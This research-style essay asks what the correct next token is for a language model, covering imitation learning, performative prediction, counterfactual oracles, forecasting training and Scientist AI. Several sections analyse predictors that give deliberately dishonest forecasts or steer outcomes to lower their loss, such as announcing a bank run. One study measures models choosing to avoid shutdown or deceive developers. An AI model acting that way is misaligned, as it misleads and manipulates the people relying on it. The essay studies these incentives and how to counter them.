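Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues tried on photo captions, still uses the original author's next token as the label after the model's own tokens have replaced some of the author's. If the model's "New" replaces "Los" in "Los Angeles", the label is still "Angeles", although the author never saw "New" and hardly anyone would follow it with "Angeles".

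Huszár's proof that this objective has the wrong optimum also shows how wrong it is. Let ε be the share of first words that the program leaves unchanged. If the model produces each first word as often as people do, then the lowest-loss prediction for the second word, y, after a first word, x, is

ε P(y | x) + (1 − ε) P(y)

Here P(y | x) is how often people write y after x, and P(y) is how often y is the second word overall. Suppose half the texts read "Los Angeles" and half "New York". With ε at one half, the best prediction after "New" is 75% "York" and 25% "Angeles". With ε at zero, the best prediction doesn't depend on the first word, so in Huszár's view a network would do best to use its memory only to count its position in the sequence. Such a model might recover from mistakes more easily, but only because its predictions wouldn't depend on the earlier words, including the mistaken ones.

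When Bengio and colleagues inserted random words instead of the model's own in the caption experiment, the overlap score still rose by 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the full method. Part of the full method's gain may have come from practice with damaged text in general rather than from learning to handle the model's own mistakes.

The next word can't be taken from another document that does begin with "New". If the original was a diary of a trip to Los Angeles, the other document's author went somewhere else, and everything after "New" will reflect that. In the boxes game, the expert opens box 2 only when the prize is in it, so recordings of the expert can't show what happens when a player opens box 2 and finds a frog. Ortega and colleagues point out that more data would not help, even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of events. In 2021, they described learning to imitate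 an expert from recordings alone as an open problem.

### Asking an expert

If no recording shows what an expert would do next, someone can ask the expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a training method that does this, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). DAgger first trains a learner on the expert's own behaviour. It then lets the learner act, records the situations the learner gets into, and asks the expert what to do in each. It adds the answers to the dataset, trains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. The researchers tested it on a racing game with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program in place of the expert.

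Their concern was that small errors compound. Suppose a model writes A, B, A, B and so on by looking only at the previous letter, and 1% of the time it repeats that letter by mistake. If it always reads the correct previous letter, it makes about one mistake in 100 letters. If it reads its own letters, a slip puts it out of step with the correct sequence until another slip puts it back. A formula that Ross and colleagues cite for cases like this gives an average of 29 wrong letters in a 100-letter sequence. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the sequence's length. With DAgger, it can grow in proportion to the length if the expert could quickly recover from any one mistake.

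But the count of 29 depends on using the original sequence as the label. An expert who saw only the previous letter and had to choose the next one would disagree with the same model output about once in 100 letters.

In DAgger, the expert answers the same question as the ghostwriter, which is what comes next in a text they didn't write. The answer gives a definite label after the Sydney sentence. DAgger also solves the problem of delusion, although Ross and colleagues were not trying to. Ortega and colleagues propose a nearly identical procedure, which they call counterfactual teaching. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action and then samples its own action. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done, and the training program scores the prediction against that. The game then continues from the model's action.

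In the boxes game, the expert's answer depends on where the prize is, not on which box the model opened, so training doesn't reward the model for treating its own pick as a clue. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum in this way treats all its past actions as interventions. They also explain why better imitation can't replace this training. The compounding errors that worried Ross and colleagues shrink as the model gets better at predicting the expert, but the delusion remains even when its predictions are perfect, as in the boxes game.

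Human experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model instead. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, gives probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student a complete set of target probabilities for every token it writes, but whose choices those probabilities describe depends on which teacher the developers chose. If the teacher treats the Sydney sentence as a sign of an ignorant writer, it will give "As" a high probability and the student will learn to carry on with the mistake. A teacher trained to correct errors will favour "Actually".

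A person could also judge the text without writing any of it. Huszár suggests that when people look over a model's output, they are checking whether it would surprise them. If the reader expects three continuations with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a model that copies those proportions has an average surprise of 1.03 nats, while one that always writes the most likely continuation has only 0.69. Minimizing the reader's surprise would therefore lead a model to write the most ordinary thing every time, which human writers don't do. Huszár restores the variety by subtracting the entropy of the model's own predictions. The result is a Kullback–Leibler divergence with the roles of the model and the human swapped relative to ordinary log loss, and it is lowest when the model matches the human proportions exactly. If a model is too simple to match them, ordinary log loss pushes it to cover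 everything people write, even if it also produces some things nobody would, whereas the swapped version pushes it to stick to the most common kind of text.

### A character with no original

A chatbot usually writes as an AI assistant, so the relevant writer may be an assistant rather than a pupil, a ghostwriter or an editor. When developers first built such assistants, no real one existed whose writing a model could have learned to predict. In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that developers had created the assistant from a description that left most of its character unspecified, and that models then filled the gaps partly with whatever people had written about language models.

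The description can even be circular. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist advised developers not to have the assistant think of itself as a next-token predictor, partly because this leaves its character underdetermined. To predict what such a character would write, a network has to predict what a next-token predictor would predict, which could be anything, since the character's words are whatever the network predicts for it. In the same comment, nostalgebraist put the responsibility on developers, arguing that most of the assistant's notable traits are ones that people chose early on, perhaps without much thought, or that models supplied because nobody had chosen. Developers could instead write a full character, as a novelist would, and be honest with it about having done so.

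Chris Leong replied that the void had shrunk because companies were putting much more effort into specifying in detail how their models should behave. The commenter evhub agreed with most of the essay but thought that training after pretraining shaped the assistant's character far more than anything people wrote about AI. Richard Ngo replied that people start with vague identities too, as when a child wants to be polite before knowing what politeness involves and learns the details later. Ngo's comparison makes the assistant seem less strange, but a child who doesn't yet know what politeness involves has no settled answer to how a polite person would reply. Detailed specifications may not have settled the matter either. In April 2026, nostalgebraist published some "subjective observations" that assistant personas seemed increasingly incoherent.

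One commenter suggested training the assistant to be a real person, such as Abraham Lincoln, by having a model judge which of two replies better fits everything Lincoln wrote. The commenter proposed this mainly as a test. If a made-up character had problems that the Lincoln version didn't, the made-up character might not be coherent enough. Lincoln's writings would rule out a lot of replies but leave many questions open. Lincoln died in 1865, before Australia was a single country and before Canberra existed, so to decide what he would say about Australia's capital, someone would have to decide how much he had learned since. Another commenter proposed that an AI simulate a person chosen at random from anywhere in the world. Someone replied that a base model already does something like this, though its training data represents some people far more than others.

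Even a complete description of the assistant would not determine the correct next word after a mistake. Suppose the description specifies a careful, honest character, and the model assigns a 95% probability to that character being the essay's writer. A careful assistant would call Sydney the capital of Australia in one of 1,000 essays, and a careless one in one of ten. If the model generates this error and treats it as evidence about the writer, the probability that the writer is careful falls to 16%, and the model should predict more mistakes. If it treats the error as an accident of sampling, the probability stays at 95%, and the character it is predicting would probably correct the error.

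## If the correct token is the one future text will contain

People edit, post and quote what language models write, so a token sampled today may appear in future text. A predictor that values low loss might judge its predictions against that text. The text could be whatever people eventually publish, or it could be the next training corpus, which omits most of what people publish but might include the model's own essay. Either would supply a real label, but the label doesn't exist yet when the model makes its prediction, and the prediction can influence it.

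### A forecast that changes the odds

Imagine that users post their essays about Australia on a website, and that the correct word after "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is the one that follows it in the posted version. 40% of users post the essay exactly as the program wrote it. The other 60% rewrite everything after the Sydney sentence, and one in six of them continues with "Actually". If the model gives "Actually" a probability of p and the program samples at a temperature of 1, the chance that "Actually" comes next in a posted essay is

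0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4p = 0.1 + 0.4p

The only fixed point is p = 1/6, or about 17%. If the model predicts a higher probability, "Actually" appears less often than predicted, and if it predicts a lower one, "Actually" appears more often. So only one prediction is accurate in this case, whereas every prediction is accurate when the label is the model's own sample.

A predictor that minimizes its loss will not make that prediction. Under the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2p + 0.2p²:

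| Forecast for "Actually" | Chance it comes next | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.100 |
| 1/6 | 17% | 0.139 |
| 1/2 | 30% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.500 |

The best forecast is 0, even though the predictor can work out that the chance will then be 10%. To see why, let q be the chance that results from the forecast. The expected loss is then

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second measures how inaccurate the forecast is. At the fixed point, they are 0.139 and 0. At a forecast of 0, they are 0.09 and 0.01. The false forecast increases inaccuracy by 0.01 but reduces unpredictability by 0.049.

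A forecast of 0 is too risky under log loss, because the loss would be infinite if "Actually" appeared. The best forecast is about 6%, which makes the real chance about 12%. The expected loss is then 0.40 nats, compared with 0.45 at the fixed point. Readers are worse off in this example because fewer posted essays correct the mistake straight away.

The share of users who post the essay unchanged determines how much the model influences the label. If nobody does, people alone produce the label, and honest prediction minimizes the loss. If everybody does, the model is predicting its own samples. Once the share exceeds one half, only forecasts of 0 and 1 can minimize the Brier loss.

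*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers whether audits would keep forecasters honest when their forecasts have this kind of influence. In Chan's model, a forecaster expects a penalty that grows with the square of the misreport. If the penalty here equals the squared distance from 1/6 (about 17%), the best forecast under the Brier score rises from 0 to only about 6%. Larger penalties bring it closer to 1/6, but none makes it exactly 1/6. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

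### Optimal and stable predictions

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two ways for a model to do well. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate model is scored on the data that its own use would produce. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss when all candidates are scored on the data that the stable model's use produces. For the posted essays, the optimal forecast under the Brier score is 0 and the stable forecast is 1/6.

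Retraining can lead to the stable forecast. If the model first gives "Actually" a probability of 50%, the word will appear in 30% of posted essays. If the model is retrained to predict 30%, the share will fall to 22%, and if it is then retrained to predict 22%, the share will fall to 18.8%. Each round cuts the gap between the share and 1/6 by 60%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is suitably curved and the data does not respond too strongly to the model. Under related conditions, they also prove that the stable and optimal models are close together, though not that they are the same.

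In this example, a predictor therefore moves towards an honest forecast if it takes each round's text as given, as a consequence-blind predictor would, and away from one if it accounts for its influence.

### How dishonest the best forecast is

The essay example illustrates a general result. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, treat a prediction as honest if it is a fixed point. They prove that every strictly proper score gives some forecasters a reason to be dishonest, even when there is only one fixed point and the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also show that if the world's response is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring prediction is almost never a fixed point that gives every outcome some probability.

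The reason is that misstating the probability slightly adds very little to the loss. Starting from the fixed point of 1/6, lowering the forecast by one percentage point adds about 0.00004 to the Brier loss through inaccuracy but subtracts about 0.0027 by making the outcome more predictable. The two effects balance only in special cases, such as when the fixed point is exactly one half.

They also prove limits on the dishonesty. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the error in the best forecast is at most the strength of the world's response times the forecast's distance from one half. For the posted essays, the limit is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points, and the actual error is 10. If one in three of the users who rewrite the essay chose "Actually", the best forecast would still be 0 but the chance would be 20%, so the error would reach the limit.

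With two outcomes, a better score could solve the problem, at least in theory. For any known limit on the forecaster's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a score under which the best forecast is as close to honest as desired. But they also prove that under every score that works, the stakes vary enormously with the probability. For example, a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and only a few cents near one half.

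With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so changing the loss function would not guarantee that the model honestly predicts text it can influence. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10. The simulated worlds were random linear functions, so this figure does not estimate the error of any real forecaster.

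A world can also have several fixed points. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The lowest Brier loss, however, comes from announcing that a run is certain. A run then happens 94.6% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.054, whereas no forecast near the 10% fixed point gets below 0.078. Log loss also favours predicting a run, with a forecast of about 97%. The AI has nothing against the bank, but in this example a near-certain run is slightly easier to predict than a probable escape.

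### The pull towards predictable worlds

Hubinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to powerful AI. In their example, a company trains a model on old stock prices and news, then trades on its forecasts. If the model takes this trading into account, it could predict a fall that happens because the prediction leads people to sell. Even a model that optimizes only its current prediction has an incentive to look for outcomes that its own forecast would make very likely. One that also optimizes later predictions might try to change how many questions people ask it.

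Hubinger and colleagues worry that predictable worlds are not generally good ones. For example, living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They see two weaknesses in the reply that people would refuse to act on a forecast of disaster. First, a predictor could select futures that merely seem good to the people reading the forecast, and people are poor judges of complicated futures. Second, people may bring about an outcome that none of them wants. An investor who hears that an asset's price will fall is better off selling, even though everyone would prefer the price to rise.

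How much damage this incentive could do depends on the predictor's influence. In the essay example, the predictor can reduce immediate corrections by only a few percentage points. A model whose forecasts guided governments or large investors could do far more, if it could also work out the effects of what it wrote.

It is also unclear where such a predictor would come from, because ordinary training on existing text doesn't reward a model for influencing its labels. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, suggests four possible routes:

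- A model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets might select among many models, and so favour one whose influence happened to improve its results.
- A model trained only on old data might generalize in this way once it could affect outcomes.
- Developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient training.

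These routes are possible, but listing them doesn't establish how likely any of them is. Hubinger and colleagues don't assume that models generally try to maximize their accuracy either.

### Scoring the forecasts that nobody reads

One reply is to score a predictor only when its answer can't have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore earns the most reward by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

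For the essay about Australia, a developer could sometimes hide the model's continuation and let the user finish the essay alone. Suppose users who write alone use "Actually" as often as users who rewrite the model's version. Because the user never sees what the model predicted, the label is in effect again the word a human writer would choose, and the best forecast is 1/6 under any strictly proper score.

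Here the answer is also accurate when people read it, but this isn't true in general. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 0 to 25. If investors saw it, a company made 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would otherwise make 6 made 7.8 when a prediction of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when investors read them. Under their formula, even a network that predicts perfectly when its predictions are hidden has an average squared error of about 19 when they are published.

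This inaccuracy is sometimes useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A forecast that a flood will come if nobody acts is valuable because readers can then build a barrier. The paper also describes a variant that hides answers only inside the world model the system uses for planning, so no real answer is hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the basic idea removes the oracle's incentive to change the real world, where people read the answer, because that world has no effect on the oracle's reward.

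The design works only for questions that someone can check when the answer is hidden. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for instance, someone would have to test it even though nobody had read the oracle's advice. The oracle must also be unable to manipulate the automated system that checks its answers. And after hiding one oracle's answer, people must not ask a second one the same question. Otherwise, the first oracle might predict a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.

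Someone could try to get the same result from a language model through its prompt, by describing a world in which people ignore its prediction. Hubinger and colleagues see several difficulties with this:

- People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as a deceptive AI taking control. The people in the described world could commit in advance to ignoring the prediction if a random number came up, but the model might not believe that the number was really random.
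- Other AI systems might predict what the model would have written and act on it, so its prediction could matter even if no person read it.

They are more hopeful about describing worlds that contain no powerful AI at all.

They also consider asking only about the past. A developer could ask about the period between the latest training text and the model's creation, or describe a past that differs from the real one. The model's output can't cause anything in that period. But the model has to represent the fact that it isn't itself in the past, and it also represents the fact that it was eventually built. It might condition its predictions on its own existence and predict only histories that lead to it. The earlier difficulty with predicting very similar models also remains. And a developer can't use this approach to forecast future events, such as changes in next year's prices.

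### Making predictors compete

Hudson's remedy allows people to read the predictions and act on them. They first request a separate prediction for each action they might take. A prediction influences events through its readers' reactions, so fixing the reaction removes that influence. But a predictor can still influence which action they choose by giving false predictions.

Suppose an editor wants as many readers as possible to finish an essay. With one ending, 50% of readers will finish, and with another, 25%. These numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm that Hudson repeats, though the original doesn't involve an editor. If a predictor reports both figures accurately, the editor chooses the first ending, a reader is as likely to finish as not, and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.69 nats. If it instead reports 20% for the first ending and, accurately, 25% for the second,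 the editor chooses the second and the expected loss falls to 0.56 nats.

In Hudson's proposal, two or more predictors answer the same question, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The editor can believe the most favourable forecast for each ending. If two predictors both report 20%, both score zero, but either could do better by telling the truth. The editor would then choose the first ending, where the honest predictor's loss is 0.69 and its rival's is 0.92, so the honest one scores 0.22. A predictor gains nothing by steering the editor towards an easier outcome, because that helps both predictors equally.

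Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker gets their preferred action and all the predictors are honest about it. The predictors have no reason to lie about the other actions, though they may be indifferent between lying and honesty. Hudson also proves that among scores that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only those that add up to a constant across predictors can achieve this. Ordinary log loss doesn't, so a developer would have to build in the competition deliberately.

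The proofs assume all the predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson also tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, training the networks to take account of their influence on the decision. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the actions they steered people towards but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. When the rivals made different predictions, competition removed it faster than training that ignored the network's influence.

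The actions are still hard to describe fully. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for predictions about several restaurants without saying what they would order at each. A predictor could still influence the meal, perhaps by forecasting a disappointing lunch so that the professor orders something cheap. Readers could respond to an essay in far more ways, and nobody could list them all.

### The next training corpus

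A predictor's standard might be only the next training corpus, much of which may be old. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that in the web collections it used, which began in 2024, only about 30–40% of the addresses had never appeared in an earlier collection, although some of the older pages had changed. The predictor can't influence unchanged text, but it might influence a new page that contains its essay.

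Suppose developers also apply the quality filter from earlier, which keeps 90% of essays that correct the Sydney sentence straight away and 10% of those that don't. The honest forecast for "Actually" is 17% among posted essays and 88% among essays that survive the filter. With a forecast of 88%, "Actually" follows in 45% of posted essays, and the filter raises that share to 88% among the surviving essays.

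A corpus can also influence the models trained on it, which then write some of the text in later corpora. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI affect how a model behaves. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in the descriptions of AI in their training data. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. They gave two others additional computer-generated documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved badly or well in high-stakes situations.

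They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and measured how often it chose the harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. One set of scenarios came from articles, and the added documents covered similar situations. A second set came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training data | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
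|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the positive documents extended to the textbook questions and remained after further training as a chatbot. After this training, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with positive documents. The evidence that negative descriptions do harm is more mixed. Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding negative documents had no effect on the textbook questions, and after chatbot training the model with negative documents did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues trained only small models, did not repeat the runs, and tested the models' answers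 to written questions rather than their actions.

Text about AI can therefore help to make itself true. A large body of text about well-behaved AI could make later models more likely to behave well, whereas essays that put Australia's capital in Sydney don't move it from Canberra. If those later models' output counted toward which token is correct, a predictor could influence its own labels, though it would need a lot of text. The researchers generated almost 15 million documents, and one essay among them would hardly matter. They didn't add their models' writing to a new corpus, or test whether any model would choose text for its effect on later models.

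### Future text, or present-day text about the future

All of this matters only if the model is predicting future text. A model asked for an article from 2050 might predict what people will write in 2050, or what someone today would write under that date. Its output can't affect text that already exists, so a model making the second kind of prediction would have little reason to steer the future.

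In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that models mostly did the second. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the present even when told to write from a later date. An earlier model often rejected newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues regarded this as weak evidence.

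In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded the first year at which present and future verbs, such as "is" and "will", became more likely than past ones. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, that year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. In two models pretrained in two stages, the year moved later after the second stage, as did the balance of tenses in the data.

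Telling a model that it was a different year had little effect on the year at which its verb tense switched. Models gave the new year as the date in 94.6% of cases, but the tense switch moved to match in only 1.7%. This suggests that a model told to write from 2040 may give the date as 2040 while still using verb tenses that fit the years of its training data. But verb tense is a narrow test, and it doesn't show what a model would count as a correct prediction.

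Hubinger and colleagues thought that developers could probably train models to predict real future text, either by presenting the data in date order or by labelling each document with its date and source. Researchers have since built similar models and datasets, mostly for other reasons. *TiC-LM* (2025) provides 114 monthly collections of web pages, from 2013 to 2024, for training models one month at a time. *DatedGPT* (2026) consists of twelve models, each trained on data up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024, and tests confirmed that each model's knowledge ends where its data does. He, Lv and colleagues also used only text that was available at each point in time for the models in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). Both sets of models are meant for research on financial forecasting, where a model that had already seen the outcome would seem better at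 forecasting than it is. *TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate part of a model on each period, so that no part learns from text written after its own period.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the vocabulary, subjects and style of web text drift steadily, and that models do worse when they train on older text and predict newer text than the other way round. A predictor judged against future text would therefore have a harder task than one judged against earlier text, even if it had no influence on what people wrote.

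Date order doesn't change which tokens count as correct during training. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) notes that shuffling a set of documents leaves a model's average loss on the set unchanged. But the order does change what is useful to learn at each point. For example, when all the documents in a stretch of training come from about the same time, the year on each one gives the model little information. Training in date order could therefore teach a model to predict text newer than anything it has seen. It still doesn't reward the model for influencing what people write next, because the training text already exists.

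## If correctness depends on what happens in the world

A loss-valuing predictor might judge its predictions against the facts that a text reports, rather than against any text. The capital of Australia is Canberra, so "Sydney" would then be wrong after "The capital of Australia is", even if most pupils would write it and even though the program sampled it.

### Three probabilities for one coin

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, use a biased coin to separate three things that a model's probabilities could describe. Suppose the coin lands on heads 60% of the time. People who see heads write about it 90% of the time, but people who see tails do so only 60% of the time (these figures are invented). The probability of heads then depends on what it is a probability of:

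- In the completion distribution, which describes what texts contain, heads has a probability of 0.54/(0.54 + 0.24), or 69%.
- In the event distribution, which describes how the coin lands, it has a probability of 60%.
- In the response distribution, which describes the best single guess, it has a probability of 100%. Someone who always guesses heads is right 60% of the time, whereas someone who guesses heads 60% of the time and tails 40% is right only 52% of the time.

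A language model gives probabilities to strings of words, so the formal definitions need a rule, φ, that assigns each string to the event it describes. "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads" are different strings for one event. For a prompt x, the completion probability of an event y adds up the probabilities of all the strings that describe it:

P(y | x) = Σ p(w | x), over all strings w with φ(w) = y

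Here p is a perfect model of the text. The event probability is the chance that y happens in the situation the prompt describes. A response predictor is a function that returns one answer for each prompt, and the most accurate predictor returns the most probable answer.

Wagner and Abend show that the completion and event distributions agree if each writer has seen the outcome and always reports it faithfully. But real writers make mistakes, lie, and leave out what seems obvious. For example, earlier research found that language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Omissions don't make the two distributions differ if they are equally common for every outcome. If people reported 60% of heads and 60% of tails, heads would make up the same share of the reports as of the coin flips.

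Guesses distort the text too. Suppose half the texts about the coin are faithful reports, and the other half are by people who know about the bias but haven't seen the toss. The second group will all guess heads, so heads appears in 80% of the texts. A model with the lowest possible loss on this corpus would give heads a probability of 80%, although the coin lands heads only 60% of the time.

Wagner and Abend think that, of the common ways to get a probability from a model, only asking it to state one is meant to estimate the event distribution. The model's token probabilities are then different from the probability it states. For example, it could give the token "60" a probability near 1 because it puts the chance of heads at 60%.

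### What the facts leave open

In the Sydney example, the facts determine which city is correct. If a model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.9, that probability would match how often the model samples "Sydney", but the model would be wrong about Australia.

Log loss is computed against a specific token, though, whereas facts make whole statements true or false. The facts rule out some continuations but don't determine which of the rest is correct. "The capital of Australia is" could also continue truthfully with "a planned city". After the mistaken answer "Sydney", "As the seat of government, Sydney is home to the federal parliament" is false, but "Actually, the capital is Canberra" and "Its opera house opened in 1973" are both true. Even "As", the first token of the false sentence, isn't wrong by itself, because it could also begin a true sentence.

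For a good deal of text they rule out nothing:

- "Canberra is the capital" and "The capital is Canberra" report the same fact, so it can't favour either wording.
- Questions and greetings make no claim. Bengio and colleagues give "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" as examples of strings that are neither true nor false as they stand.
- An essay about an imaginary beach has no real beach to match. Its later sentences can contradict its earlier ones, but the first sentence can say anything.
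- "The next paragraph describes the climate" is true if the model goes on to describe the climate. The model can make it true by acting, so the four-step argument applies again.

As with the anthem and the beach, the predictor could lower its loss by choosing an easy subject. If it scored itself on each statement it chose to make, its essays would consist of obvious facts such as "Canberra is in Australia".

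### Training on outcomes

For claims about the future, a developer can get a label by waiting for the outcome. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they chose a random date from the period when betting was scheduled to be open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a probability, and its reward was minus the Brier score. The model saw each question only once, because on a second pass it could have remembered the answer.

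They tested it on 1,265 later questions. The best version also trained on 100,000 computer-generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. Lower Brier scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The best trained version | 0.190 | 0.062 |
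| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved the model's forecasts, but the market's were still much better. One training method made the model badly overconfident, with 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and many at exactly 0% or 100%. The model gave a 0% chance to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. Turtel and colleagues blame a step that rescaled the rewards separately for each question, which weakened the heavy penalty for confident mistakes. A training method can therefore reward bad forecasts even when the outcomes provide sound labels.

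Later work has extended the approach. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27% and halved its calibration error. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) trained a model that searches the web for its own evidence. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. The difference is tiny, and if the scale is the same as in the table, both models did slightly worse than always answering 50%.

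A model that can search might find the answer instead of predicting it. Afifi and colleagues removed search results published after a cutoff date. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a stricter precaution for reinforcement learning, which was to use only questions whose answers would become known after training had finished. But the outcomes came too late to serve as rewards during that training.

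Developers also have to choose the label. Changing it can change the best forecast, whereas switching between strictly proper scores doesn't, as *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from training on prices in busy prediction markets than on final outcomes. If an event has a 70% chance, a single outcome is a noisy guide to that chance because the event either happens or doesn't. A market price of 70 cents on the dollar would be a much better guide. But if traders wrongly settle on 60 cents, the best-scoring forecast is 60%, because the forecaster is then predicting what traders believe, which is usually close to the truth.

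All these systems answer short questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) goes beyond yes-or-no questions, and its 8-billion-parameter model became competitive with much larger ones. But the paper leaves out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them, and the same difficulty would arise for an essay.

### Writing as a means to an outside label

In these forecasters, the reasoning has no correct next token. It mainly affects the reward by changing the final probability, although Turtel and colleagues also penalized gibberish in some runs. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) applies the same arrangement to ordinary text. A model reads the start of a real document, writes out its reasoning, and then predicts the next token. It gets a reward only if that token matches the document.

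This all-or-nothing reward favours the best single guess. If A, B and C follow a prefix 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model that always names A is right half the time, while one that names each token in proportion is right 38% of the time. *RLP* (2025) uses log probabilities instead. The reward for a passage of reasoning, or "thought", is

ln p(next token | prefix, thought) − ln p′(next token | prefix)

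where p′ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that hasn't seen the thought. If the copy gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.9 after thinking, the thought earns 0.41 nats. A thought that makes the real token less likely has a negative reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict the next segment of a document instead of the next token.

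So a model can write a lot of text without being scored on whether it predicted that text. A loss-valuing predictor that cared only about the final token would have a definite target, and would write whatever thoughts helped it predict that token, whether or not they were true. If the document is the pupil's essay, "the capital is Sydney" may be a more useful thought than "the capital is Canberra", because the label is still what the pupil wrote.

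### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, which would help people understand the world without pursuing goals in it. In the 2026 version by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, the central predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, rather than continuing text. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05.

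Most of the training data would still be text that people wrote, but software would first turn each item into a true statement. If a pupil writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the record becomes "a pupil wrote that the capital of Australia is Sydney", along with the source and date. Bengio and colleagues call this a communication act. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs, and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

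The predictor then has to explain why people wrote what they did, and one explanation it must consider for any claim is that the claim is true. It has no labels showing which claims are true. Yoshua Bengio used the flat Earth as an example in an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. Even if many people said the Earth was flat, the predictor could conclude that they shared a false belief, because this would fit better with everything else known about the planet. A model scored on the next token would instead have to predict how often people make the claim.

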